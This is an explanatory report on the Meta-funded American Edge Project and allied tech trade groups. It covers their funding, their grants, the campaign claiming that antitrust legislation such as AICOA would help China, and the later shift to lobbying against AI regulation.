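# The American Edge Project and the industry-funded case that tech antitrust helps China

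## The groups, their funders and the bill they opposed

The American Edge Project is a US advocacy group that campaigns against new regulation of the largest American technology companies. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, paid for the group's launch in late 2019. By October 2025 the group had spent about $164 million, much of it on promoting the claim that antitrust action against large American technology firms would weaken the United States in its competition with China. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress, which are also funded by technology companies, have made related arguments. All three opposed a bill called the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA).

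### What antitrust law does and what AICOA would add

Antitrust law is meant to keep businesses competing. The main American statutes, the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914, forbid rivals from fixing prices or dividing up markets, and forbid a dominant firm from winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting out competitors. Under the same laws, the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission reviews planned takeovers and may sue to block them or attach conditions. A company does not break the law just by being large. To win a monopoly case, the government generally has to define a market, prove that the firm dominates it, and prove that particular conduct harmed competition there, which takes years against a company with lawyers like Google's or Amazon's.

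AICOA, first introduced in Congress in 2021, would instead set rules of conduct in advance, and these would apply only to covered platforms, meaning online platforms large enough to meet the bill's thresholds. The best-known rule concerns self-preferencing, a platform's favouring of its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group* gives the usual example, Amazon putting its own products at the top of its search results. A small company that sells phone chargers through Amazon, for instance, competes with Amazon's own brand, and Amazon decides which charger a shopper sees first. The small company may have the better charger and still appear on the second page. It has little recourse under existing law unless someone can prove a full monopoly case. AICOA could make the ranking itself an offence, subject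 to conditions and defences that supporters and opponents have disputed since the bill was introduced.

The bill was part of a larger push. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills aimed at Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, and three of them had Senate counterparts that also cleared committee with bipartisan votes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook secretly funded campaign to kill anti-Big Tech legislation*. One proposal would have required a dominant platform to show that a takeover was harmless, whereas today the government has to show that it is harmful. Congress did not pass most of the package. Senators reintroduced AICOA as S. 4746 in June 2026, and TechNet, another industry association, issued a statement on it on 10 June.

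### Who has to name their donors

American Edge is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. The Internal Revenue Service's label for this category, which Intellispect reproduces with the group's tax data, covers civic leagues and "social welfare" organisations. Such a group may campaign on policy and need not publish its donors' names. Each year it files a Form 990, a public return that lists its income, spending, officers' pay and grants. The public copy can also show the number and size of large gifts, though not who gave them.

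NetChoice is a trade association, a body that member companies fund to represent their interests. Its tax category, 501(c)(6), doesn't require it to name its members, but trade associations usually do, since much of their influence in Washington comes from a long list of famous companies. Outsiders rarely learn how much each member pays. American Edge's exact total income is public, but outsiders can't tell who provided most of it.

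### The four groups

American Edge is oddly small for its budget. It had one employee in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *American Edge*, presumably Doug Kelly, its chief executive since September 2021. Three part-time directors sit above him: Bradley Smith, the president, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission and a well-known opponent of campaign-finance rules; Chris Carney, a former Democratic congressman; and Susana Martinez, a former Republican governor of New Mexico. The 2025 return, as summarised in Grantable's *American Edge*, lists pay of $294,000 for Kelly and $60,000 for each director, who worked an average of three hours a week. The website shows the two parties in balance, but the Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* notes that Smith was the only one of the three directors named in the incorporation papers.

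Contractors do the work. In the year to October 2023 the group spent $30.4 million, of which $28.8 million went on outside services other than management, law and accounting. Intellispect lists FP1 Strategies, a Republican consultancy, at $24.2 million, a firm called Cavalry at $9.1 million, and Global Strategy Group, which works mostly for Democrats, at $6.3 million. (Those three payments add up to more than the whole year's spending. The likely reason is that the form asks for contractors' pay by calendar year, and most of 2022 fell in the group's previous and much more expensive financial year.)

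NetChoice, a much older group, opened in Washington in March 2001, backed by online businesses that faced barriers to e-commerce. NetChoice's *About Us* gives its mission as making the internet "safe for free enterprise and free expression". Steve DelBianco runs it, and its board includes Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. NetChoice took in $22.6 million in 2024. Its members in January 2026 included Amazon, Meta, Netflix, OpenAI, Snap, X, and Waymo and Wing, which are subsidiaries of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It is best known for suing states over their internet laws. The Intercept reported in April 2024 that NetChoice had donated more than $800,000 to organisations that later filed court briefs supporting its side.

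TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, belonged to NetChoice from 2019 until early May 2024, including throughout the first fight over AICOA. NetChoice defended the app against state bans almost until the day it left. Two people told Politico that the office of Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had pressed the association to drop TikTok. The membership is awkward for an association that warns Congress about helping China, but it doesn't refute the China argument, which depends on what antitrust would do to American firms.

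CCIA was founded in 1972, and its president is Matthew Schruers. Its members in December 2025 included Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, eBay, Intel, Samsung and Uber. It is an unexpected opponent of antitrust bills, since it was active in the cases over IBM, AT&T and Microsoft and used to lobby against mergers that would reduce competition. More recently it has commissioned reports critical of AICOA, and Schruers has attacked the Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against Amazon. He argued that smart antitrust policy focuses on harm to consumers and leaves alone the sectors whose customers are satisfied.

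Chamber of Progress is the newest of the trade groups. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, founded it in 2021, with Amazon, Facebook and Google among its first corporate backers. It places itself on the centre-left, which gives the industry a voice among Democrats that NetChoice, which argues for limited government, doesn't provide. According to the group's own description, carried in the National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*, its corporate partners have no vote on its positions and no veto over them. But they can stop paying, which gives the group a reason to consider what they want.

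Meta publishes a list of organisations it worked with in 2025. It lists NetChoice and CCIA among its associations and coalitions, and American Edge among "third-party groups". Chamber of Progress is not listed, but Meta calls the list "representative", so the omission doesn't prove that Meta no longer funds it. The list doesn't give payment amounts. It includes groups that agree on very little, such as the Federalist Society and the American Constitution Society, and Meta warns readers not to treat a listing as an endorsement.

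### American Edge's income and where it came from

American Edge's financial year ends in October. Grantable has compiled the figures from all six of the group's Form 990s. The only year that Intellispect and Cause IQ also cover in detail is 2023, and all three list the same revenue for it, to the dollar.

| Year to October | Revenue | Spending | Grants to other groups | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
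| 2020 | $4.0m | $2.7m | $100,000 | Facebook, in a single gift |
| 2021 | $34.0m | $21.6m | $277,500 | Facebook, according to an unnamed source of CNBC's |
| 2022 | $47.5m | $46.8m | $107,500 | Not public |
| 2023 | $31.9m | $30.4m | $313,500 | Not public |
| 2024 | $24.1m | $34.0m | $247,500 | Not public |
| 2025 | $26.1m | $28.2m | $160,000 | Not public |
| Total | $167.6m | $163.7m | $1.2m | |

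There is good evidence that Facebook gave the American Edge Project its first $4 million. Tony Romm of The Washington Post reported in May 2020 that Facebook was involved in the new group. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, replied that the company was one of many funders, according to Pixel Envy's *Reporting Live From This Glass House*. Two years later the Tech Transparency Project obtained the group's first Form 990 and passed it to the Post, where Cat Zakrzewski and Elizabeth Dwoskin reported on it. The return covers 10 December 2019 to 31 October 2020 and lists only one donation, of $4 million. Facebook had said during that period that it was contributing, which implies that the donation was Facebook's.

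Stone's claim of "many funders" is hard to reconcile with the return, at least for the months it covers. By 2022 the Post was hearing instead that Facebook had provided a "seed grant" and that American Edge had since found many more financial supporters. Pixel Envy thought the claim about other supporters was plausible but noted that nobody could yet check it.

An unnamed person familiar with American Edge told the Post why Facebook wanted a separate group. "Facebook can't be the messenger," the person said, adding that people would believe the message less if it came from the company. According to the Washington Examiner's account of the Post's findings, some of the campaign's material disclosed American Edge's backing, but none disclosed its tie to Facebook.

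The evidence that Facebook gave the $34 million is thinner. In 2023 CNBC found the sum listed in the group's newly released tax return as a contribution from an anonymous donor, and a source told its reporters that the donor was Facebook. The group's total revenue for the year covered by the return was $34,025,000, so if the source was right, all but $25,000 came from one company, and the "many more" supporters had still contributed almost nothing by October 2021. But the attribution depends on one unnamed person. In the part of the reply to CNBC that The Daily Upside quotes, Kelly doesn't mention the money, but refers to threats to "America's technological edge" and describes American Edge as "leading the charge to make sure everyone is aware".

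In 2024 Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* put Meta's known contributions at $38 million, citing the tax records and CNBC, and stated that the source of the next $47.5 million was unknown. (The $38 million is made up of the same two sums as in the table. Transformer dates them to fiscal 2019 and 2020 because a tax form carries the year in which its period begins.) Kelly sent Transformer a statement about a $1.4 trillion Chinese plan to overtake the United States in technology, which ended, "It matters greatly which country builds the future." Meta did not respond.

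The donors behind roughly $130 million, more than three quarters of American Edge's total income to date, are not public. There is a decent circumstantial case that much of it came from Meta, which seems to have supplied nearly all of the group's income in its first two years and still named it among its partners in 2025. But no published document or source ties any particular sum after October 2021 to Meta, and other technology companies had their own reasons to fund the same message. The evidence supports attributing $38 million to Meta, and it is much stronger for $4 million of that than for the rest.

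### Grants to the coalition

American Edge presents itself as a coalition and pays some of its members. In its first year it made eight grants of between $7,500 and $25,000. The largest went to the Lexington Institute, a conservative defence think tank, which in October 2020 published a 21-page report on why national security requires a strong technology sector. Lexington disclosed the report's funder on the last page. The Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council and the Center for Individual Freedom received $15,000 each. The National Black Chamber of Commerce, Americans for a Balanced Budget and the Trade Alliance to Promote Prosperity received $10,000 each. The Financial Services Innovation Coalition and the Partnership for Innovation and Empowerment received $7,500 each.

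Four more members of the coalition, including NetChoice, received money directly from Facebook, according to the Tech Transparency Project. Together with the eight, that means at least 12 of the 24 members were taking money from either Facebook or American Edge. The count is fair, but it combines different kinds of relationships. It is normal for a trade association to collect dues from Meta. A small chamber of commerce with a $10,000 grant from a group its readers may never have heard of is in a different position, particularly when its president then writes opinion articles on the donor's theme, as the National Black Chamber of Commerce's president did in February 2021. That chamber had received money directly from Facebook from 2015 to 2019, and it dropped off Facebook's published list in 2020, the year the American Edge grant arrived.

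The grants probably did little to change the opinions of several recipients. The Tech Transparency Project acknowledges that the Center for Individual Freedom, a broadly conservative think tank, would naturally oppose regulation. Its better evidence concerns groups that usually worked on other issues or whose output changed. The Trade Alliance to Promote Prosperity mostly posted about drug prices, yet it regularly promoted American Edge. Half of the Twitter posts by Americans for a Balanced Budget's innovation centre between 3 June and 3 August 2021 promoted American Edge's articles and polls. The Financial Services Innovation Coalition wrote to Congress asking it not to vote on four of the House antitrust bills "without serious changes". This doesn't prove that the recipients would have stayed silent without the money, but a congressional office that heard from a Black business group, a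 drug-pricing group and a defence think tank was hearing from three organisations with the same donor.

The grants have continued on a similar scale. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, received $32,500 in 2023. In 2024, the US Pan Asian American Chamber of Commerce received $40,000 and the Financial Services Innovation Coalition received $35,000. American Edge made 14 grants in 2025, and Grantable found no first-time recipients among them. The grants total about $1.2 million over six years, less than one per cent of what American Edge spent.

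### The watchdog's own donors

Much of this picture comes from the Tech Transparency Project, whose own funding has also been questioned. Its parent, the non-profit Campaign for Accountability, announced the findings in *TTP Investigation* on 17 May 2022. The project began as the Google Transparency Project and took a large donation from Oracle, which was then fighting Google in court. When the Post asked about the project's current donors, Michelle Kuppersmith, the parent body's executive director, replied that "we don't release a comprehensive list", that hardly any non-profit that appeals to the public does, and that the project already discloses more than the rules require. Pixel Envy doubts that the project is a front for anyone's rivals, but argues that a group that exposes hidden funding should name its own major funders.

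That criticism is fair, but it does little to weaken the findings on money. The $4 million and the eight grants come from American Edge's own tax return, which anyone can look up. The project's leanings could, however, affect how it interprets those figures. It describes American Edge as a group that Facebook "could keep at arms' length but still control", but the payments listed on a Form 990 don't establish who makes a group's decisions.

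## American Edge's China advertising, from antitrust to AI

American Edge's first advertisement, in August 2020, was a cheerful spot about technology in a year when people could rarely meet. It took no policy position and ended with the words "Technology is keeping America connected". The second was about national security. According to the American Edge Project's *New Ad Highlights America's Technological Advantage as 'Vital to National Security'*, it starred James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO commander, and Frances Townsend, who had advised President George W. Bush on homeland security. By 1 October, four groups that had received American Edge grants had tweeted a national security advertisement from American Edge, all with the hashtag #Debates2020.

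The Tech Transparency Project, which traced the early campaign, says its messages were hopeful in the first year and then turned to fear. The security theme predates that turn, but in 2021 American Edge had a new set of bills to connect it to.

### The House bills and "Who Will Lead?"

The House Judiciary Committee voted on the six antitrust bills on 23 and 24 June 2021, according to *The House's Antitrust Legislative Package* (2021) by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. On 23 June, American Edge published a blog post on "five ways" the package would let China win. The next day it claimed in a press release that the bills would "embolden China", and included quotations from both parties to show that the worry was bipartisan. Two of the three quotations came from Eric Swalwell and Zoe Lofgren, Democrats whose districts include Silicon Valley, so they were weak evidence of what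 other Democrats thought. In July, two former senators who advised the group, Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad, wrote in The Washington Times that Beijing stood to become "the biggest beneficiary" of the package.

"Who Will Lead?" followed on 16 August 2021. The script published by the American Edge Project never mentions China. A narrator praises American technology companies, complains that "some Washington politicians" support policies that would make them fall behind, and adds that "these overreaching bills will strengthen our adversaries." The advertisement identifies the adversaries by showing the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. iSpot.tv, a company that measures television advertising, estimated that the spot cost about $1 million and made 260 million impressions between 17 August and 26 September. (An impression is one showing to one viewer, so repeat viewings count.)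 The Tech Transparency Project objected that there was no evidence that regulating Facebook would help North Korea in the world market, and the advertisement contained none.

A later spot, "Threats", was blunter. Its script, also from the American Edge Project, warned of new laws that "will empower Chinese companies at the expense of America's tech innovators", and asked who would build the future, "China or America?" The script lays out the China argument but does not explain how a rule about, say, Amazon's search results would empower a Chinese company.

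By mid-2022, with AICOA before the Senate, American Edge had switched to ads featuring small-business owners. Brookings' *History repeats itself with Big Tech's misleading advertising* describes two of them. In one, Larry Melton, a plumber from Gilbert, Arizona, couldn't understand why Congress would "take away the technology we use every day". In the other, Renee Carlton of Corinth, Mississippi, feared that new laws would leave small businesses "dependent on China". Neither ad named a bill. Brookings, which takes donations from Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, complained that viewers could not tell what legislation the speakers feared or how it would cause harm. That is a fair complaint about nearly everything American Edge broadcast in this period, because viewers can't check a claim about an unnamed law.

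Facebook, meanwhile, was running advertisements under its own name that welcomed updated internet regulation. It listed privacy, moving data between platforms, election interference and Section 230, but not antitrust.

### How the campaign reached Congress

American Edge bought television time on political programmes such as *PoliticsNation* on MSNBC. It targeted its Facebook advertising more precisely, aiming some advertisements mainly at Texas, California, Florida, Illinois, New York and Washington, DC, and making versions of "Who Will Lead?" for the constituents of particular members of Congress. Another round in November 2021 again singled out individual members.

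It also sponsored the morning newsletters from Axios, Politico and Punchbowl that congressional staff read. These are better value than prime-time television for an advertiser whose intended audience is a few hundred legislators and their aides. Politico's marketing department told the Tech Transparency Project that its *Morning Tech* newsletter reached 82% of Senate offices and 43% of House offices.

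| Spending | Period | Amount | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 2021 | Close to $3m | iSpot.tv's estimate |
| Newsletters | February to October 2021 | $935,000 | Tech Transparency Project's estimate, from weekly rates |
| Facebook | August 2020 to December 2021 | $786,508 | Tech Transparency Project's count |
| YouTube | To December 2021 | At least $68,600 | Tech Transparency Project's count |
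| YouTube, possibly undeclared | To December 2021 | About $325,000 | Tech Transparency Project's estimate, from view counts |
| Facebook, on AI | February to June 2024 | $150,000 to $190,000 | Transformer's analysis of Meta's advertising library |

The second YouTube figure is the least reliable. American Edge had declared spending $18,600 on one video with 137,000 views, or 13.6 cents a view. The Tech Transparency Project applied that price to four other videos, assuming that almost every view was paid for.

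By December 2021, the Tech Transparency Project could account for $5.4 million of American Edge's advertising. That was less than a quarter of the $24.3 million that the group's tax returns show it had spent by the end of October 2021. Some of the difference must have gone to production, consultants and polling, and some may have gone to advertising that nobody outside the group has traced.

Former officials lent the message authority by serving on three advisory boards. Townsend and Stavridis led the one on national security, and Chambliss (a Republican) and Conrad (a Democrat) led the one on the economy. Greg Walden, a former Republican congressman, and Heidi Heitkamp, a former Democratic senator, led the one on the open internet. Stavridis's profile disappeared from the website without an announcement in the summer of 2021. By June 2024 the security board also included Joseph Dunford,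 a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA. Loretta Sanchez, a former Democratic congresswoman, had replaced Heitkamp. The advisers and coalition members wrote opinion articles. Karen Kerrigan, whose Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council had received a grant, wrote in California's *Orange County Register* that small businesses would be "collateral damage" of the Senate's antitrust bill.

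### The Ipsos polls

Many of those articles relied on polls that American Edge had paid for. It commissioned five from Ipsos, a large market research company, between autumn 2020 and September 2021.

Ipsos questioned 1,362 registered voters online for the first, from 17 to 23 September 2020. According to the American Edge Project's *Voters Are Concerned That the U.S. is at Risk of Falling Behind* (2020), 81% agreed that it was "dangerous for the U.S. to fall behind countries like China, Russia, and Iran" in technology, and 63% thought Chinese companies would take the lead unless the country acted soon. The respondents came from online panels and similar sources, not a random sample of the population, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply. The questions are a bigger problem than the sample. The one about falling behind invites agreement, since hardly anyone thinks it is safe to fall behind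 Iran. The memo reports no question about antitrust. The closest one asked whether the next president should make it a priority that technology companies "are not overburdened by regulation and can compete globally". This combines two questions, and the 61% who said yes were the smallest share for any of the four priorities reported.

The August 2021 poll, an Ipsos survey of 708 registered voters in 32 competitive "frontline" House districts, did ask about break-ups. Only 14% supported breaking up technology companies, and the American Edge Project's *Nine-in-Ten Voters in Key Frontline Districts* said there was "virtually no constituency" for it. Another 42% wanted no more regulation than already existed, and the remaining 44% apparently wanted something in between or didn't know. Much of AICOA falls between those two positions because it is a set of conduct rules, though one of the other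 House bills could have led to break-ups.

Ipsos also tested loaded statements. Eighty per cent of respondents agreed that technology companies need better rules on data and small business, but that "breaking up U.S. tech companies does not actually fix any of these problems". Someone who wanted strict new rules could agree with that as easily as someone who wanted none. When presented with claims about the risks of break-ups, 77% found it believable that they might expose infrastructure to cyber-attacks, and 70% that they might make terrorists harder to find. When the pollsters described a Democratic candidate who favoured break-ups, a three-point Democratic lead became a two-point deficit, but with a sample of 708, neither number can be reliably distinguished from a tie.

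Other pollsters got very different answers. Vox and Data for Progress found 59% in favour of breaking up the largest technology companies in 2021, although Data for Progress is a progressive group. In May 2022 the Tech Oversight Project, which was campaigning for AICOA, reported big majorities for the bill in Arizona, Georgia, Nevada and New Hampshire in *Senate Battleground Voters Overwhelmingly Support Antitrust Measures and Reining In Big Tech* (2022).

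In an industry survey from April 2025, support for antitrust action varied with the wording of the question. In TechNet's *Echelon Insights Attitudes Survey Toplines* (2025), half of voters backed antitrust efforts to break up large businesses, but only 25% backed "continuing Biden administration efforts to break up American tech companies". TechNet interprets this as affection for American technology. But the second question also mentioned Biden, and Republican support was 9%, so it is unclear whether "Biden" or "American" lowered support.

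Polls by news organisations are less open to this suspicion, but they seldom cover the bill. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found voters more worried about large technology companies than about the government. That is evidence of distrust, but little evidence of what voters think of any particular remedy. The same limitation applies to the 2019 Pew survey that the Tech Transparency Project cites against American Edge, in which 79% worried about how companies use their data.

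The industry polls are most believable in their finding that few voters put tech regulation first. Only 19% in the frontline districts called regulating technology companies a top priority, against 61% for national security. In a July 2022 poll for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 1% wanted Congress to put it ahead of everything else. A legislator could reasonably conclude that doing nothing about antitrust would lose few votes.

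### Other campaigns against the bill

The biggest known advertising campaign against AICOA, run by CCIA, made little use of China as an argument. In June 2022 The Wall Street Journal put total spending on advertisements against the bill at $36 million, and NetChoice's *Big Tech Has Spent $36 Million on Ads to Torpedo Antitrust Bill*, an extract from that article, gives CCIA's share as more than $23 million. Under the slogan "Don't Break What Works", CCIA ran commercials in swing states warning that the bill could end Amazon's guaranteed two-day delivery. Most of the money was spent in a short period, with Axios' *Antitrust bill's progress sparks tech lobbying splurge* (2022) reporting $22 million of television advertising in the week of 27 May alone. When senators reintroduced the bill in June 2026, CCIA's *Don't Break What Works Campaign Releases Statement on the Reintroduction of AICOA*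 (2026) attacked it over shipping, free Google services and its similarity to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, but did not mention China.

American Edge spent $46.8 million on all its activities in the year to October 2022, so its absence from the extract's list of main spenders doesn't show that the China theme had little money behind it. The extract may omit the group because its commercials named no bill.

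Other groups also invoked foreign threats. The Consumer Technology Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and asked why Congress was considering laws that make "us less safe". The Connected Commerce Council, which receives money from Google and Amazon, asked Facebook users, "Should Washington adopt Chinese-style economic policies?" Those who clicked "No" landed on a petition against the House antitrust bills. The council portrayed China as a model that American regulators were copying, whereas American Edge portrayed it as a rival that would benefit from antitrust action.

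### The turn to AI

After AICOA stalled, American Edge kept the slogan about the "competitive edge" but switched from antitrust to AI. Transformer found that between February and June 2024 American Edge ran more than 150 Facebook advertisements about AI, which between 6 million and 7.5 million people saw. The group warned that regulating AI would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. One advertisement included the phrase "pro-China legislation". In many, the group asked readers to write to Congress against "anti-innovation legislation", again without saying which. The advertisements cost at most $190,000, well under one per cent of the group's spending that year.

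On 27 June 2024 American Edge had one of the eight national advertising slots in CNN's presidential debate. The American Edge Project's *Highlights Importance of U.S. Leadership in AI and Innovation* includes the script of "Sarah", an ad in which a software entrepreneur praised American AI and warned that China wanted to surpass it. Axios reported that "Values", an ad from May 2025, had a seven-figure budget for cable, streaming and social media. It described a race with China for "both open- and closed-source" AI. The wording is unusual for a television commercial but natural for a group funded by Meta, which had made its Llama models free to download.

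American Edge developed the point in a report on Chinese open-source AI, which Fox News covered. The report called China's free models a "Trojan horse" for Communist Party values, and advised Washington against "unilateral restrictions" on exporting American AI systems or on access to them. After years of warning about Chinese power, American Edge was now also opposing one of the tools for containing it. There is a case for that position, because countries that can't get American models may take Chinese ones, but it also suits Meta, which gives its models away.

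American Edge's antitrust messages from 2021 and 2022 are the "five ways" post, "Who Will Lead?" and the small-business spots. The 2024 Facebook advertisements are about AI regulation, as is the group's 2025 call for a five-to-ten-year pause on state AI rules. The commercials "Sarah" and "Values" and the group's November 2025 guide to the AI race are also about AI, though in the commercials the group calls for nothing more specific than protecting America's edge. American Edge addressed both antitrust and AI in one document, a report on American AI leadership. According to Florida Politics, the group used the report to ask policymakers to avoid burdensome AI regulation and to bring antitrust actions only on clear evidence of harm to consumers.

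Doug Kelly, the chief executive, defends the advertising as public information. He told Transformer that American Edge was running "a comprehensive campaign to inform people about the threat to our future", and that intelligence officials had long warned of the danger of losing the country's lead. The threat is real enough, and a private group is entitled to talk about it. But American Edge also claims that particular American laws would help China, and China's wish to lead in technology doesn't show that. The group has also been careless with its favourite figure. The $1.4 trillion plan that Kelly cited to Transformer covered technology generally, but the group's report on AI leadership described the same sum as state investment behind China's "pursuit of AI supremacy".

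Build American AI, a richer group than American Edge, now also runs advertising, but on AI regulation rather than antitrust. It is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors, and an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that had announced $100 million for the 2026 elections. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that Build American AI would spend eight figures on advertising by the spring, mainly to press for federal AI rules in place of state ones. In 2026 it also paid social media influencers.

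### Effects on opinion and votes

There is no good evidence that American Edge's advertising changed anyone's opinion or any vote in Congress. Impressions and views only measure how often a video played, not whether it persuaded anyone. Its video "High Stakes" had 1.2 million views on YouTube but 68 on Twitter, where the group had its largest following, and 84 on Facebook, which suggests that American Edge paid for the YouTube audience.

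The closest thing to a test of persuasion was a November 2021 poll for another group, Chamber of Progress. Pollsters read voters arguments for and against antitrust legislation, and opinion in battleground districts and swing states moved 38 points towards opposition. So the right arguments can shift answers within a single interview. But the sponsor had an interest in which arguments voters heard, and answering a pollster is different from half-watching a commercial.

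*Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress' most aggressive oversight* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022) reported that the industry's effort in Congress seemed to be working. But the $95 million was spent on lobbying rather than advertising, and the article gives several other reasons for the bill's trouble. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, told donors that it lacked the votes. Republican leaders in the House opposed it, and the Senate was short of time. Some Democrats worried about its effect on content moderation, and Alex Padilla, a Democratic senator from California, had objected that it could hamper efforts against hate speech and disinformation. Amendments had addressed concerns about privacy and security, so security arguments did have some influence on senators, but former officials were making those arguments directly to Congress in the same months. Politico reported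 that Democrats in close races might be backing away, and they had reason to notice the commercials in their states. However, the best-documented swing-state campaign was CCIA's, which was about two-day delivery.

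## The China argument against AICOA and the answers to it

Trade associations and former security officials tried to explain how the bills would help China, which American Edge's commercials had not done. Their claims are specific enough to check against AICOA's text, but the text has changed a good deal since 2021, so whether a claim is right can depend on the version.

### The bill from 2021 to 2026

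The House Judiciary Committee approved the House version of AICOA 24 to 20 in June 2021, according to the Miami Herald's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). That October, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Senate version. The U.S. Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2021) lists 11 co-sponsors, six of them Republicans. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in January 2022, though six Republicans voted against it. In May, Klobuchar released a revised draft to replace the committee's text if the bill reached the floor, but the full Senate never voted on it. She introduced the bill again in 2023, and the committee did not take it up.

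The lead sponsor of the current bill, S. 4746, is Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the committee. Its five co-sponsors are Klobuchar, Dick Durbin, Josh Hawley, Sheldon Whitehouse and Cory Booker. CCIA's *Senate Reintroduces Outdated Competition Bill* (2026) correctly says that AICOA has "shed co-sponsors" since 2021.

The most relevant versions of the *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* are the committee text that Congress published in March 2022, Klobuchar's May draft of the Senate bill, and the Senate bill of June 2026.

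| | March 2022 | May 2022 draft | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American users | 50 million a month, or 100,000 business users | Same | 34% of people over 12 each month, or 34% of households as subscribers |
| Size | $550bn in US sales or market value ($30bn in earnings for private companies), or one billion users worldwide | $550bn in US sales or market value, or one billion users worldwide | $175bn in average annual revenue |
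| "Critical trading partner" test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Businesses with no rights under the bill | Security risks, and businesses under the control of China's or another adversary's government | Same | Same, plus businesses organised under those countries' laws |
| Proof needed for the security defence | More likely than not | Same | Clear and convincing evidence, with records from the time |
| Maximum penalty | 15% of US revenue | 10% | 10%, with a minimum of 1% |

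A critical trading partner is a company that can restrict a business's access to its own customers or to tools it needs to serve them. The 2026 bill also renames covered platforms "systemically important platforms".

### The industry case

CCIA made the China argument most fully in September 2021, in *Former Intel, Defense Officials*, a post on its blog, Project DISCO. The post was about the whole package of House bills, some of which went much further than AICOA.

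CCIA complained that American companies would have to give better treatment to products from overseas competitors, while those competitors "would not be obligated to provide similar treatment." NetChoice had said before the bills were introduced that they would "kneecap" American companies.

CCIA and NetChoice also warned about the access that the legislation would require platforms to give. AICOA would require a covered platform to let other businesses connect to the software and hardware features its own products use, and to let them export the data their own activity generates. CCIA said that under the House bills, an American platform could not refuse to connect with a state-owned enterprise controlled by a foreign adversary. Carl Szabo, NetChoice's general counsel, said the legislation would "open up American data to dangerous and untrustworthy actors".

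The claim that the bills would hurt research is less developed. CCIA credited American leadership partly to strong public and private investment in research, and warned that the bills would take "a sledgehammer to leading U.S. services" in app stores, search and cloud computing. Presumably, the reasoning is that the big platforms fund research with profits from products that work together, and a law against favouring those products would reduce the profits.

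Chamber of Progress endorsed a similar argument in June 2026, when it signed a joint letter organised by ITIF, a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Opposition to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S.4746)* (2026) predicts slower innovation at home and "a stronger competitive position for state-backed rivals abroad".

The groups also made arguments that had nothing to do with China and could be right even if the China argument is wrong. By 2026 they were leading with these. CCIA's statement on S. 4746 is about prices, free shipping and the failure of similar laws overseas, in keeping with its advertising about Amazon Prime deliveries. Amy Bos of NetChoice said the bill would open maps in search results, pre-installed apps and built-in security to legal challenge.

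### The former officials' letters

On 15 September 2021 twelve former national security officials wrote a letter to the leaders of the House, which Axios published in *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021). The best known were Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director; Dan Coats and John Negroponte, both former directors of national intelligence; Michael Morell, a former acting CIA director; and Frances Townsend, who helped lead American Edge's national security board. The others, all former senior defence or intelligence officials, were Robert Cardillo, James Foggo, Sue Gordon, Rick Ledgett, Jan Tighe, Michael Vickers and Sandy Winnefeld.

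The letter argued that Beijing builds up "national champion" companies, and that breaking up American giants without touching Huawei, Tencent, Baidu or Alibaba could hold back innovation that the United States needs. It asked only that Congress study the security implications before going further. But it was mainly about forced break-ups and bans on acquisitions, which were in other bills in the package, not in AICOA.

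Axios noted that several signatories had joined the boards of organisations funded by or working for companies such as Google and Amazon. Politico went further in an article headlined "12 former security officials who warned against antitrust crackdown have tech ties". The journalist Glenn Greenwald cites that article in *Former Intelligence Officials, Citing Russia, Say Big Tech Monopoly Power is Vital*. Townsend's tie to American Edge is the one most directly relevant to the China argument.

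On 18 April 2022, two months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Panetta, Morell and Townsend signed another letter, this time joined by James Clapper, Jane Harman, Jeh Johnson and Michael Rogers. The *Open Letter from Former Defense, Intelligence, Homeland Security, and Cyber Officials* (2022) was more about Russia than China. It praised American platforms for countering Russian disinformation and cyber-attacks, and warned that rules on equal access would "provide an open door for foreign adversaries" to American software and hardware. It asked the committees responsible for defence, intelligence and homeland security to review the legislation. TechNet promptly endorsed the request.

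A footnote disclosed that Johnson's law firm had technology clients with an interest in the legislation, and said the views were personal. The letter disclosed nothing about the other six officials and did not mention Townsend's work with American Edge. Johnson's firm, Paul, Weiss (2022), announced the next day that Johnson and the other officials had drafted the letter.

A third letter from 2022 came from Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to President Trump; John Ratcliffe, a former director of national intelligence; and Brian Cavanaugh, a former White House aide. They told congressional leaders that AICOA and a related bill on app stores would leave American technology companies vulnerable to the Chinese Communist Party. The most serious allegation came from the journalist Lee Fang, who reported in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*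 (2024) that CCIA had paid O'Brien's consulting firm, American Global Strategies, at least $1,012,500, and that the letter did not mention the payment. The firm did not respond to Fang's request for comment.

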